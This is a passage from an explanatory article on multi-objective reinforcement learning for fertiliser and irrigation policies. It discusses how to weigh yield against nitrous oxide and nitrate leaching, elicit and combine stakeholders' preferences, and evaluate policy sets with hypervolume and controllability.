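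Wang and colleagues also put a weight of 100 on each kilogram of N2O, equivalent to 500 kg of grain or $100. This is slightly above the EPA's damage estimate at a discount rate of 1.5%. If their emissions are measured in N2O-N, as their training data were, the weight is $64 per kilogram of N2O, close to the estimate at 2%. D is the best of the available policies in both cases. Their fertiliser weight is harder to defend as a price, because it equates a kilogram of nitrogen with 10 kg of grain, about twice the market rate in the Corn Belt trials.

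### Why good outcomes cannot justify the weights

Wang and colleagues took their weights for yield, fertiliser and water from earlier research. They tried several weights for leaching and N2O, compared the outcomes for 2012 and chose 30 and 100, respectively, because these gave superior results. But judging one outcome superior to another already requires a standard for comparing grain with pollution.

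On the menu, training at λ = 0.2 produces E, λ = 1 produces D and λ = 2 produces B. Each policy is the best one for its own weights. A grain trader comparing the three outcomes might prefer 0.2, while someone who runs a climate programme might prefer 2. The designers can't tell from the outcomes which weights are right unless they already have a standard, such as a damage cost or a required yield. If they have one, they should state it and derive the weights from it.

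A standard is unnecessary only when one set of weights leads to a policy that dominates the policy from another set. But the dominated policy is evidence of poor training, because a well-trained agent with positive weights would not have produced it.

Designers also cannot set the weights by choosing those that give the highest total reward. E scores 9.2 at λ = 0.2, D scores 7.0 at λ = 1 and B scores 5.0 at λ = 2. The scores fall because the penalty grows, so anyone who chose the weights this way would set the penalty to zero and get E with a score of 10. The score would be higher because the penalty had been removed, not because the farm was doing better.

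Designers can still train policies with several weights and let a person choose among the outcomes, as long as they report who chose and what the alternatives were. To compare the policies, they should score them all with the same formula.

### Five reward functions in Florida and Zaragoza

Tao and colleagues scored all their policies with every formula. They used DSSAT to simulate maize in Florida in 1982 and in Zaragoza, Spain, in 1995. Each day an agent could apply up to 160 kg of nitrogen per hectare and up to 24 litres of water per square metre.

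The first reward function is profit in dollars, with grain at $0.158 per kilogram, nitrogen at $0.79 per kilogram and water at $1.10 for each litre per square metre. The next three make water free, make nitrogen free or double the price of nitrogen. The fifth adds the leaching penalty and uses rounder weights of 0.2 for grain and 1 each for nitrogen and water. The team trained a neural-network version of Q-learning for each reward function and selected one policy for evaluation. The comparison policy followed a guide for growers in Florida and a survey of farmers' practices in Zaragoza.

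| Florida: reward function | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Water (L/m²) | Leaching (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growers' guide (no training) | 360 | 394 | 213 | 10,772 |
| Profit | 200 | 120 | 36 | 10,852 |
| Free water | 200 | 732 | 59 | 11,244 |
| Free nitrogen | 19,920 | 108 | 6,205 | 10,865 |
| Double nitrogen price | 160 | 102 | 35 | 10,358 |
| Leaching penalty | 200 | 138 | 39 | 10,926 |

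| Zaragoza: reward function | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Water (L/m²) | Leaching (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers' practice (no training) | 250 | 752 | 4 | 10,990 |
| Profit | 240 | 330 | 0 | 10,477 |
| Free water | 200 | 1,068 | 6 | 10,923 |
| Free nitrogen | 10,640 | 324 | 0 | 10,626 |
| Double nitrogen price | 120 | 336 | 0 | 9,601 |
| Leaching penalty | 200 | 390 | 0 | 10,589 |

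The agents respond to prices. When nitrogen was free, the Florida agent applied almost 20 tonnes per hectare, a hundred times as much as the profit agent, and grew only 13 kg more grain. Doubling the nitrogen price reduced the dose by a fifth and the yield by 5% in Florida, and reduced the dose by half and the yield by 8% in Zaragoza. The profit policies earned 45% more than the comparison policy in Florida and 55% more in Zaragoza.

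The experiment does not show that the leaching penalty reduces leaching. In Florida, leaching was 39 kg under the policy trained with the penalty, slightly more than the 36 kg under the profit policy. The profit policy also scored higher on the reward that includes leaching (1,673 against 1,651), so the agent trained with the penalty had not found the best policy for that reward. In Zaragoza, the profit policy already had almost no leaching, so there was little for the penalty to reduce.

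The rounder weights may partly explain this, because they also lowered the weight on water relative to grain. In the profit reward, using one litre of water per square metre cancels out 7 kg of grain, compared with only 5 kg in the reward with the leaching penalty. Both agents trained with the penalty used more water than the profit agents, and extra water can carry more nitrate below the roots. To isolate the effect of the leaching penalty, the team would have needed to keep the other exchange rates the same.

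Most of the reduction in leaching in Florida came from pursuing profit. The profit policy reduced leaching by 83% compared with the growers' guide, while using less nitrogen and water and growing slightly more grain. Because it did better on all four measures, the improvement doesn't depend on any price for nitrate, although the result comes from a single simulated season.

A damage cost does matter in the choice between the profit policy and the free-water policy. Both apply 200 kg of nitrogen, but the free-water policy produces 392 kg more grain and 23 kg more leaching. If water were free, the extra grain would be worth having only if each kilogram of leaching caused less than about $3.40 of damage, the value of 17 kg of grain at $200 per tonne. The lowest European estimate for ecosystem damage is higher than that, so the profit policy would be better at any of the European estimates. The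 free-water policy would be better for a field like the second one in the lake example, where the damage cost is $0.50 per kilogram.

A farmer can use a policy trained with a leaching price without measuring leaching. Tao and colleagues first trained agents that could observe 28 simulator variables, including daily leaching. They then trained a second network to imitate those agents' decisions using 12 variables that farmers can observe, such as rain, soil moisture and growth stage. In Florida, the network that imitated the leaching-price policy produced the same results as the original. Agents trained directly on the 12 variables did much worse and ended up applying no nitrogen or water.

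### The case against pricing pollution

One objection is that damage estimates usually measure harm by what people would pay to avoid it, which gives less weight to harm to poor people because they can pay less. The EPA values a small reduction in the risk of death at the equivalent of $10.05 million per life saved in the United States. It scales this figure in proportion to income elsewhere, so the figure is about $1 million in a country with a tenth of the US income. This scaling matters because deaths from heat and cold make up the largest share of the damage in two of the three models. Carleton and colleagues, whose work the EPA cites, estimated the cost of these deaths at $15 to $65 per tonne of carbon dioxide with income-based values and $46 to $144 with the same value for everyone.

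The EPA replies that its figures describe what people would pay given their incomes, and do not rank the worth of their lives. A policy passes the agency's cost-benefit test if the winners could fully compensate the losers, and the agency studies separately who bears the harm. The winners don't have to pay that compensation, so a nitrogen policy can pass the test even if a farmer keeps the profit and the neighbours drink water contaminated with nitrate.

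Another objection is that money cannot make up for some losses. If fertiliser pollution wipes out the last population of a fish species, a larger harvest next year does not bring it back. Damage estimates that leave out tipping points in effect price that part of the harm at zero. When designers have good reason to fear irreversible damage, a limit on pollution is safer than a price based on average harm.

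The dispute over discounting is just as hard to resolve. The EPA bases its discount rates on observed interest rates, which reflect how people trade their own money over time. Critics can reasonably doubt that this is enough to decide how much a farmer today should care about people in 2150. For N2O emitted in 2026, lowering the discount rate from 2.5% to 1.5% more than doubles the damage cost.

Clark goes further and argues that the uncertainties are too great for any monetary estimate to be useful. He cites uncertainty about discount rates, economic growth and future technology, and warns that highly uncertain dollar figures could mislead people when agencies compare them with more concrete costs. These real difficulties are a good reason to publish ranges. He also cites doubt about whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which contradicts very strong evidence.

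The usual reply is that a reward that leaves out N2O still gives it a price, which is zero. In 2008 a US appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule on these grounds, finding that the value of cutting carbon emissions was uncertain but "certainly not zero". Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped to bring the social cost of carbon into US policy, told the journalist Lisa Friedman that under the new guidance "feelings, not facts" would guide decisions.

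The menu partly supports this reply. At $200 per tonne, choosing E implies that a kilogram of N2O does at most $57 of harm, and choosing D implies a figure between $57 and $291. A limit also implies a price, through its multiplier. But the implied price only describes the choice, and doesn't show that the person who made it had the right to decide for everyone the pollution affects.

A choice can be reasonable even if it doesn't rank first at any exchange rate. C is one example, so if a farmer wants it, the designers should ask why before they adjust any weights. The reason may be the contract for 8.5 tonnes per hectare, which belongs in the problem as a constraint.

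## Setting weights by asking people, and whom to ask

Designers can ask the people who will use a policy, or live with its effects, what they want, instead of relying on prices and damage costs. The resulting weights depend on how the designers ask and whom they ask.

### Why a percentage needs a range

Suppose a designer asks a farmer how important yield and N2O emissions are, in per cent, and the farmer answers 50 for each. The question is ill-posed because it doesn't specify how much yield or N2O is at stake. Avoiding a total crop failure matters far more than raising the harvest from 9.6 to 10.0 tonnes, although both concern yield.

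Designers often fill this gap by rescaling each objective so that the worst outcome on the menu scores 0 and the best scores 1. The table shows the invented menu rescaled this way with equal weights, first with all five policies and then without E.

| Policy | Yield (t/ha) | N2O (kg/ha) | Score with all five policies | Score without E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 8.0 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
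| C | 8.8 | 2.2 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| D | 9.6 | 2.6 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| E | 10.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 | – |

D has the highest score on the full menu. As with the Chebyshev formula, deleting E makes B the winner, even though nobody chose E and the farmer's answer hasn't changed. This happens because deleting E changes the exchange rate implied by "50%". With ranges of 4 tonnes and 3 kg, equal weights make a kilogram of N2O equivalent to 4/3, or about 1.33, tonnes of grain. Without E, the ranges are 3.6 tonnes and 1.6 kg, so the rate rises to 2.25, above the 1.455 at which B overtakes D.

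The usual remedy in decision analysis is *swing weighting*, which asks about specific changes instead of importance in general:

1. Write down the worst and best value of each objective among the available policies.
2. Ask the farmer to imagine a season with the worst of both, 6.0 tonnes of grain and 4.0 kg of N2O.
3. Ask which change the farmer would make first, raising the yield to 10.0 tonnes or cutting N2O to 1.0 kg. Give that change 100 points. Suppose it is the yield.
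4. Ask how many points the other change deserves on the same scale. Suppose the answer is 30.
5. Divide the points by the ranges. Yield gets 25 points per tonne and N2O gets 10 points per kilogram, so the exchange rate is 0.4 tonnes per kilogram and D is the best policy.
6. Turn the result back into a choice, by asking whether the farmer really would give up 400 kg of grain to avoid a kilogram of N2O.

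If E then drops out, the designer has to ask again with the new ranges. A consistent farmer would now give about 18 points to the N2O change, because it covers only 1.6 kg. The percentage weights move from 77 and 23 to 85 and 15, but the exchange rate is still 0.4 and D still scores highest. A farmer who repeats the 30 points is probably still thinking about importance in general, and the designer should go back to asking about concrete choices.

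Swing weighting also assumes that every tonne is worth the same across the range. That is false for the farmer whose contract requires 8.5 tonnes, because the tonne that crosses the threshold is worth much more than the next one.

### Learning from choices

People can reveal an exchange rate without stating one, as in the earlier choice of D over E. If the farmer also prefers D to B, and the preference is a weighted sum, the rate lies between 0.286 and 1.455, and D is the best policy throughout that range.

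Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, do not assume a weighted sum. They assume that the user has a utility function that never falls when an objective improves, and that each answer reflects the true utilities plus random error. They model the function with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives every policy an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty. After each answer, the program updates these estimates and picks the next policy to ask about, favouring those that might beat the current favourite by a wide margin. It asks only about available policies. This approach could represent the preferences of a farmer who prefers C to both B and D, which no exchange rate can explain, but the model assumes a smooth function and would blur a sharp threshold.

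The team compared several kinds of question. In pairwise questions, the user compares the current favourite with one new option. In ranking questions, the user places each new option in an ordered list, so the program also learns how the losing options compare with each other. With simulated users and five objectives, ranking led to better options than pairwise questions did, in fewer steps.

Fifty online workers then tried the methods on job offers that differed in salary, days at home and length of probation. They reached options of similar quality with every method in one minute, and ranking was the most popular. But the workers answered for a fictional person whose tastes the researchers had described. The test therefore shows that people can use the interface, but gives little evidence that it can identify their own preferences.

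Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam used their own judgement to choose among 75 non-dominated traffic-light settings with 11 objectives, mostly delays and queues for different road users. Both were satisfied after ranking 8 to 12 settings, and they chose the same one. With pairwise questions, they looked at 20 or more and chose different settings. Both found the tool useful, but nobody can check whether another of the 75 would have suited them better.

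### When the objectives also have to be learned

A crop simulator already calculates yield and leaching, so only the trade-off between them is unknown. Other goals have no formula, such as a village's possible wish for the surrounding farmland to look well kept. Several recent methods learn the reward functions themselves from comparisons between short clips of behaviour.

Most of them use the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring the first clip depends on the difference in total reward:

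P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of second − reward of first))

If the first clip is worth 1 unit more than the second, the person picks it 73% of the time, and if it is worth 3 units more, 95% of the time. The algorithm adjusts its estimated rewards until they fit the recorded choices, then uses those rewards to train a policy.

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, ask a teacher which clip is better *under a given set of weights*. They assume the teacher can answer for any weights and never contradicts an earlier answer. On standard benchmarks, the method performed about as well as an agent with the true rewards, apart from a lower hypervolume on one benchmark. It performed better than that agent in simulations of energy storage and motorway driving.

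The teacher, however, was a program that calculated its answers from the true rewards. In each round of feedback, it judged 300 pairs of clips under each of ten sets of weights, giving 3,000 answers. A person would find that many questions a burden, and each one would be hard to answer. For example, "Which season is better if yield counts for 30% and N2O for 70%?" again gives percentages without the ranges of yield and N2O they apply to.

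*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses disagreement between teachers by learning a separate reward model for each one, then training a set of policies with different trade-offs between the models. Its main experiments used two conflicting programmed teachers, for example one that rewarded a simulated robot for speed and one that rewarded it for saving energy. Two simpler approaches, averaging the learned rewards and pooling all the answers into one reward model, made almost no progress. LEMUR came closest to matching an agent given the true rewards.

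The scoring favours methods that learn several policies, because it uses whichever policy suits each teacher best. It could use policy E for a farmer and policy B for an environmental agency, although a single field can follow only one. The fairest comparison is between LEMUR and another method that also learned six policies. LEMUR had a clearly higher hypervolume on one of the four tasks, and the results on the other three were too close to show which method was better.

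Adikari and colleagues also ran a small test with themselves as the human teachers. Two of them each answered 200 questions in less than half an hour, one favouring fast running and the other calm movement, and LEMUR produced a gait in between. This shows that the method can work with human answers, but outsiders with real disagreements might be less consistent.

People sometimes can't choose between options, and most methods throw such answers away. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) add "incomparable" to the possible answers and treat it as evidence that the objectives conflict. In their model, this answer is more likely when one option is much better on some objectives and much worse on others.

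Their results are mainly mathematical. With two objectives and enough varied comparisons, the answers are enough to identify both objectives, though not which label belongs to which, and the exact strength of the conflict. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives can fit the same answers, and only their sum is certain. No number of comparisons alone could therefore separate yield, N2O and leaching. This is a strong reason to measure an objective directly whenever a simulator or sensor can do so.

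### Reading preferences from behaviour

A designer can also infer weights from what people do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for the weights that would make the observed behaviour likely. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, extend it to groups whose members have different preferences but obey the same prohibitions. Their algorithm groups the records of behaviour by type of person, estimates weights for each type and looks for states that everyone avoids.

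They tested it on simulated travellers crossing a small grid. Half preferred grass, half preferred rocks, and none could enter water. From 20 unlabelled journeys, the algorithm identified both groups and inferred that water was forbidden. It also marked some harmless squares as forbidden because nobody had visited them. The researchers had to specify how many groups to look for.

This kind of error could be serious on a farm. If no farmer in the records fertilises in July, the reason could be a rule, a lack of machinery that fits between tall plants, or habit. The weights are ambiguous too, because a farmer who applies more than the recommended rate may care little about pollution or may overestimate the risk of running short of nitrogen. Existing behaviour also reflects existing prices, so someone who chooses E when emissions are free has shown only that they won't give up 0.4 tonnes of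 grain without compensation to prevent 1.4 kg of N2O.

### What farmers in the Midwest preferred

Wang, Jang and colleagues surveyed 71 farmers in the US Midwest, with the largest group from Iowa, and kept 54 responses after removing incomplete and careless ones. They posted the study as a preprint in 2025, and *Smart Agricultural Technology* published it in 2026.

The farmers compared five nitrogen plans for a simulated maize field in Ames, Iowa, using 1999 weather. One was an expert plan that applied all the nitrogen at once. The other four came from agents trained with different penalties. The agent for plan 1 was penalised for leaching, the agent for plan 4 for the labour of each application, the agent for plan 3 for both and the agent for plan 2 for neither. The table shows yield and nitrogen converted to metric units, and leaching in kilograms calculated from the percentages.

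| Plan | Yield (t/ha) | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Applications | Leaching, as shown to farmers | Leaching (kg/ha) | Net income ($/acre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 9.23 | 224 | 1 | 100% | 0.26 | 684 |
| 1 | 9.26 | 179 | 8 | 35% | 0.09 | 693 |
| 2 | 9.17 | 165 | 6 | 62% | 0.16 | 700 |
| 3 | 9.19 | 169 | 3 | 38% | 0.10 | 708 |
| 4 | 9.25 | 175 | 4 | 54% | 0.14 | 707 |

At first the farmers saw only the dates and doses. They ranked the plans and rated how likely they were to trust each one. After learning which plan came from an expert, which came from AI, and what each would achieve, they ranked and rated the plans again. The table gives the averages, where 5 is the best score.

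| Plan | Preference before | Preference after | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.13 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 3.11 | 2.60 | 3.04 | 3.13 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 2.96 | 3.52 | 3.39 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 2.83 | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 3.21 | 3.70 | 3.21 | 3.39 |

Plan 4 became the clear favourite, and 44% of the farmers ranked it first. With 54 people, differences in average rank of less than about 0.6 could easily be chance, so the order of the other four is uncertain. The farmers learned the source and the results at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which changed their minds. Many said that net income mattered most, but income can't fully explain the ranking, since plan 3 earned a dollar more than plan 4 and ranked well below it.

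Finally, the farmers divided 100% between four factors. On average they gave 40% to yield, 24% to the amount of fertiliser, 19% to the number of applications and 17% to environmental impact.

These percentages have the same flaw as the 50–50 answer. The plans' yields differed by less than 1%, or about 80 kg per hectare, but most farmers probably had a whole harvest in mind when they gave yield 40%. Avoiding a kilogram of leaching is worth 0.4 kg of grain if the percentages apply to single kilograms, but about 200 kg if they apply to the differences between the five plans, which is more than in any of the three published reward functions compared earlier.

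The weights also predict the farmers' rankings poorly. Applied to the differences between the plans, with less fertiliser and fewer applications counted as better, they rank plan 4 first, as the farmers did. But they rank plan 1 second and plan 2 last, the reverse of the farmers' order. The eight applications in plan 1 may have bothered the farmers much more than a weight of 19% suggests.

Another problem is that the survey presented leaching as percentages, which made a small change look large. A fall from 100% to 35% meant a fall from 0.26 to 0.09 kg per hectare. Even at €24 per kilogram, the highest European estimate for ecosystems and drinking water combined, that difference is worth only about $4 per hectare if a euro equals a dollar. The plans' net incomes differed by up to $59 per hectare, so a farmer who knew the absolute amounts could reasonably have ignored leaching. On an unirrigated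 field in Florida, where simulated leaching reached 97 kg, the same percentages would describe a cut of 63 kg, and we can't tell from the survey how farmers would respond to a cut that large.

### A trust score that falls when pollution falls

Wang, Jang and colleagues next turned the survey into a formula, so that an agent could pursue farmers' trust as a second objective:

trust = ability × benevolence × integrity

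They set integrity to 1, assuming a reputable and open design team. Ability is the product of four terms:

- The yield divided by 8,649 kg per hectare, the US average in 1999.
- A term that equals 1 at a dose of 196 kg of nitrogen and falls on either side.
- A term that equals 1 for two or three applications and falls for any other number.
- A term that rises with the share of applications in April and May.

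Benevolence depends only on leaching:

benevolence = exp(−((leaching − 0.14) / 0.1)²)

Benevolence is highest when leaching is 0.14 kg per hectare, as it is under plan 4. Wang, Jang and colleagues reason that lower leaching may suggest an agent that puts the environment ahead of farmers' practical needs, while higher leaching suggests waste. The formula therefore gives a field with no leaching the same benevolence, 0.14, as a field that leaches 0.28 kg per hectare.

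The survey gives little support for this peak. Farmers may have liked plan 4 for its income or yield, and the agent that produced it ignored leaching, so the figure of 0.14 was incidental. After the explanation, farmers trusted plan 3 more than plan 4 (3.58 against 3.39), although plan 3 leached less. Some respondents did object to efforts to reduce leaching because they feared for their income, but the designers could address that concern by protecting income directly.

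The dose term also conflicts with the farmers' answers. The farmers most often said they applied 150 or 200 pounds per acre (168 or 224 kg per hectare). Both are 28 kg per hectare from the formula's ideal, a gap at which the term cuts the trust score by 88%. This helps explain why none of the five plans scored above 0.04. The expert plan scored 0.01, although farmers trusted it most after the explanation. Wang, Jang and colleagues suggest that people trust human experts in general, but the expert plan already had the second-highest trust rating when the farmers didn't know who had written it.

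They then trained an agent on two objectives: the trust score, and a reward based on yield, fertiliser and leaching. They used equal weights to choose a policy from the resulting Pareto front.

| Plan | Reward | Yield (kg/ha) | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Leaching (kg/ha) | Applications | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with trust | 1,747 | 9,245 | 190 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.867 |
| Trained without trust (plan 1) | 1,763 | 9,248 | 180 | 0.09 | 8 | 0.0002 |
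| Expert | 1,697 | 9,248 | 224 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.01 |

The new plan looks sensible because it needs two applications instead of eight and loses almost no yield. But no farmer has rated it, so its trust score shows only that the agent learned to maximise the formula. (The formula as printed gives plan 1 a score of about 0.006, which is still far lower.) The equal weights also need a scale that the preprint doesn't give. On the raw numbers, plan 1's 16-point lead in reward would outweigh any difference in trust.

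Restoring the labour cost, which the team had removed from the reward for this experiment, would have been simpler and might have achieved much the same. At the team's own figure of $3 per application, the new plan would score 1,741 points and plan 1 would score 1,739.

The formula works worst in unusual weather. With 20% less rain, the yield under the trust-aware policy fell by only 3%, but trust fell from 0.87 to 0.14, mainly because hardly any nitrate leached. With 5°C of warming, the trust-aware policy still applied 190 kg of nitrogen, while an agent trained without trust applied 60 kg and grew almost as much grain (4,873 kg against 4,901 kg). The dose term had rewarded the policy for following farmers' normal-year habits even in conditions where they made no sense. Wang, Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the model needs recalibrating for such conditions and recommend surveying more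 than 200 farmers.

### Whose answer should count

A larger survey of farmers would not fix every problem with the benevolence term. Farmers know best how many times they can drive onto a field and how much risk to their income they can bear, but that knowledge does not settle how much nitrate other people should drink. The survey left out the people who use the water, yet the trust score makes farmers' tolerance of leaching part of the agent's objective.

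It would be better to use farmers' answers only for the weights on labour, timing and income. The weight on leaching should come from the people it affects, from a legal limit, or from damage costs, which roughly account for harm to people who were not asked. The agent can still aim for plans that farmers will accept, since a plan only protects people if farmers follow it. Designers can do this without rewarding pollution by treating acceptance as a constraint, such as a limit of three applications.

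Farmers might object that outsiders can demand cleaner water at no cost to themselves. This objection is fair if researchers ask only whether people want less pollution, but much weaker if they ask what people would accept in return, for example higher water bills or food prices. Many farming families also drink from nearby wells, so they too have an interest in cleaner water.

### Combining people who disagree

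Once the designers have decided whom to ask, they need a rule for combining the answers. Suppose a farmer would give up 0.2 tonnes of grain to avoid a kilogram of N2O, and a climate group would give up 3 tonnes. The table shows each policy's score at each party's exchange rate, rescaled so that the party's worst policy gets 0 and its best gets 1.

| Policy | Farmer | Climate group | Average | Lower of the two |
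|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| E | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

**Averaging the weights** gives different answers depending on how they are expressed. The average exchange rate is 1.6, which selects B. Expressed as percentages, the same preferences put 17% and 75% of the weight on N2O, and their average of 46% corresponds to a rate of 0.85, which selects D. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. An agency whose true rate is 2 would get D by answering honestly alongside this farmer, but could get its favourite, B, by claiming 3. Averaging favours whichever group sends more people, too. With 54 farmers at 0.2 and one outsider at 3, the average is 0.25, which selects E. The median is harder to manipulate, but here it would be 0.2 whatever the outsider answered.

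**Averaging the utilities** selects D, which takes very little from the farmer and gives the climate group most of what it wants. This result depends on rescaling both parties' utilities to the same range, which assumes that the farmer's best and worst outcomes matter exactly as much as the group's. The ranges are a problem here too, because without E the average would select B.

**Protecting the worst-off** means choosing C, the policy with the highest score in the last column. If the farm can mix policies, using D on 62% of the land and B on the rest gives both parties about 0.81, more than either gets under C. The rule guards against sacrificing a minority, but one person with extreme views can determine the outcome for everyone.

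**Negotiating a limit** avoids comparing utilities. The two sides only have to agree on a number, such as 2.2 kg of N2O, even if their reasons differ. What they agree on depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the farmer can then carry on with E, they have no reason to accept a worse outcome without compensation. Moving to D would cost the farmer the equivalent of only 0.12 tonnes of grain, or $24 at $200 per tonne, so even a small payment could secure it. If the law instead imposed A when talks failed, the farmer would have to pay for permission to emit more. Negotiation can produce good deals, but it leaves the parties' initial rights unquestioned and gives nothing to people who aren't part of the talks.

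### Multi-objective learning as a tool for pluralism

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general way to build such choices into AI systems. *Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system act as people want, and *pluralistic* alignment is the problem of doing so when people want different things. The paper's examples mostly concern language models, where the conflicting goals might be giving helpful answers and avoiding harmful ones.

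The proposal gives each value, such as yield or clean water, its own entry in the reward vector, and gives each person a utility function over those entries. A *welfare function* then combines the personal utilities into one number. The system also learns a set of policies in advance. The paper describes an earlier system in which an agent that notices a user's displeasure apologises, revises its estimate of the user's preferences and picks another policy from its set. Vamplew and colleagues knew of no system that combined all these parts.

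One welfare function they discuss is the *generalised Gini* function, which sorts people from worst-off to best-off and gives the largest weight to the worst-off. In the example with the farmer and the climate group, it selects D if the worse-off party gets two-thirds of the weight and C if that party gets four-fifths. Another is Nash welfare, the product-based formula that Fan and colleagues used for fairness, which selects D. Multiplying one party's utility by ten doesn't change the Nash ranking, so neither party gains by reporting its utility on a larger scale. But the ranking does depend on which outcome counts as zero. If E, which sets the climate group's zero, is no longer available, Nash welfare selects B.

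Critics could fairly say that this only replaces an argument about the weight on N2O with one about the weight on the worst-off, which no algorithm can settle. But the second argument is at least easier to have in the open, because the designers can show everyone which policy each rule selects and what it means for each party. Someone who defends four-fifths over two-thirds is defending C over D, and has to explain to the farmer why avoiding 0.4 kg of N2O justifies losing 0.8 tonnes of grain.

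Vamplew and colleagues raise several difficulties themselves. A single utility function written in advance may represent the average person and neglect minorities. Letting people vote on the learned policies avoids this, but it takes time and has the known weaknesses of voting systems. Most algorithms handle only two to four objectives, so giving every stakeholder a separate objective soon becomes impractical. The two-layer version reduces this last problem because the number of objectives depends on how many values there are, not how many people, so a thousand residents who disagree about yield and N2O would still choose from the same five policies.

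The proposal also requires designers to list the stakeholders before weighing their interests. Nitrate can take years to travel from a field to a well, so some of the people who will drink it may not have moved to the area yet, or been born. They cannot answer a survey or bargain over a limit. Designers could add a representative for them, with a utility function based on health standards, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give that representative.

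## Checking the policies before relying on them

Choosing a policy from the menu is only reliable if the figures are right. For real policies, the figures are averages over a limited number of simulated seasons, and the policy that looks best probably does so partly because the weather in those seasons happened to suit it. Before comparing policies, designers should therefore run each one through many new seasons that were not used in training or in picking the best training run.

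### Scoring a whole front

*Hypervolume*, the size of the region that a set of policies dominates, depends on the reference point. Designers choose a point worse than any outcome they care about, say 5 tonnes of grain and 5 kg of N2O. Policy D grows 4.6 tonnes more than that and emits 2.4 kg less, so it dominates a rectangle of area 4.6 × 2.4 = 11.04. The overlapping rectangles of the five policies on the front together cover an area of 15.56.

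The table shows the area that only one policy covers, which is what the score would lose without it.

| Policy | Reference 5 t, 5 kg | Reference 5 t, 10 kg | Reference 0 t, 5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| B | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| D | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| E | 0.40 | 2.40 | 0.40 |

Moving the reference from 5 to 10 kg makes E six times as important, and moving it from 5 to 0 tonnes does the same for A, although no policy has changed. An algorithm that is good at finding extreme policies can therefore win or lose a comparison because of an arbitrary choice of reference. D alone achieves 71% of the original score and C adds only 2%, yet C is the policy that meets the 8.5-tonne contract with the least N2O.

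*Expected utility* averages over the people who might use the set. For each exchange rate, it takes the score of the best available policy:

expected utility = average over λ of [highest value of yield − λ × N2O in the set]

If every λ between 0.2 and 2 is equally likely, the front has an expected utility of 6.83 tonnes, compared with 6.74 for D alone. The other four policies add only 0.09 tonnes for the average user. This figure is easier to interpret than an area, but averaging hides large differences between users. At λ = 2, for example, having B is worth 0.6 tonnes. Removing C has no effect, because the formula represents everyone's preference as a weighted sum.

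### Do the weights control the policy?

Both scores also assume that each user gets the policy in the set that suits them best, but a preference-conditioned network may not produce that policy. Suppose a faulty network produces B when a farmer enters λ = 0.2, D at λ = 1 and E when an environmental agency enters λ = 2. A working network would produce the same three policies in the opposite order, so both networks have the same hypervolume and expected utility. But the faulty network gives the farmer a policy worth 7.7 instead of 9.2, and the agency one worth 2.0 instead of 5.0.

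The faulty network lacks *controllability*, which de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues study in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (May 2026). They measure it separately for each objective. After running the agent with many sets of weights, they rank the runs by the weight on that objective and again by the return the agent achieved on it, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means more weight always brought a higher return, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means more weight always brought a lower return.

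They tested a version of PPO that takes the weights as an input on three games: Tetris, a game where many snakes compete for food, and a battle game between two teams. For comparison, they trained ordinary PPO, which ignores the weights. They trained 30 agents per method in each game, kept the best performer and ran it with 30 evenly spaced sets of weights.

| Game | Hypervolume, PPO with weights | Hypervolume, ordinary PPO | Correlation for each objective, PPO with weights |
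|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.43 | 0.13 | Clearing several lines 0.87, fast drops 0.73, rotations 0.70 |
| Snake | 1.02 | 1.17 | Food −0.16, remains of other snakes −0.66, avoiding death 0.96 |
| Battle game | 0.37 | 1.33 | Avoiding death 0.52, experience 0.74, destroying towers 0.06 |

Ordinary PPO had both higher hypervolume and higher expected utility in two of the three games, although nobody can steer it. It had found one strong all-round behaviour, much as D alone provides most of the menu's hypervolume. The correlations reveal problems that the other scores don't. In Snake, putting more weight on eating the remains of other snakes made the agent eat fewer of them, which de las Heras Molins and colleagues think may reflect a badly designed reward.

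The correlation ignores the size of a change, so an agent that cut N2O by one gram at each step would score a perfect 1. The evenly spaced weight settings also vary all three objectives' weights at once, so even a perfect agent may get a lower return on an objective whose weight has gone up. Because the team kept the best performer of 30, a typical agent may be easier or harder to control.

A stricter test is to raise one weight while keeping the ratio between the others fixed. A perfect agent then never does worse on the objective that gained weight. If a dirtier policy scores higher than a cleaner one at λ = 2, it must lead by more at λ = 1, where pollution is penalised less. An agent that switches from the cleaner policy to the dirtier one as λ rises has therefore made a mistake at one of the two settings. For a crop agent, designers can plot average N2O against λ and look for any rise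 too large to be due to chance. The same plot would help expose coverage collapse, in which a network neglects most of the possible weights.

### What a wrong weight would cost

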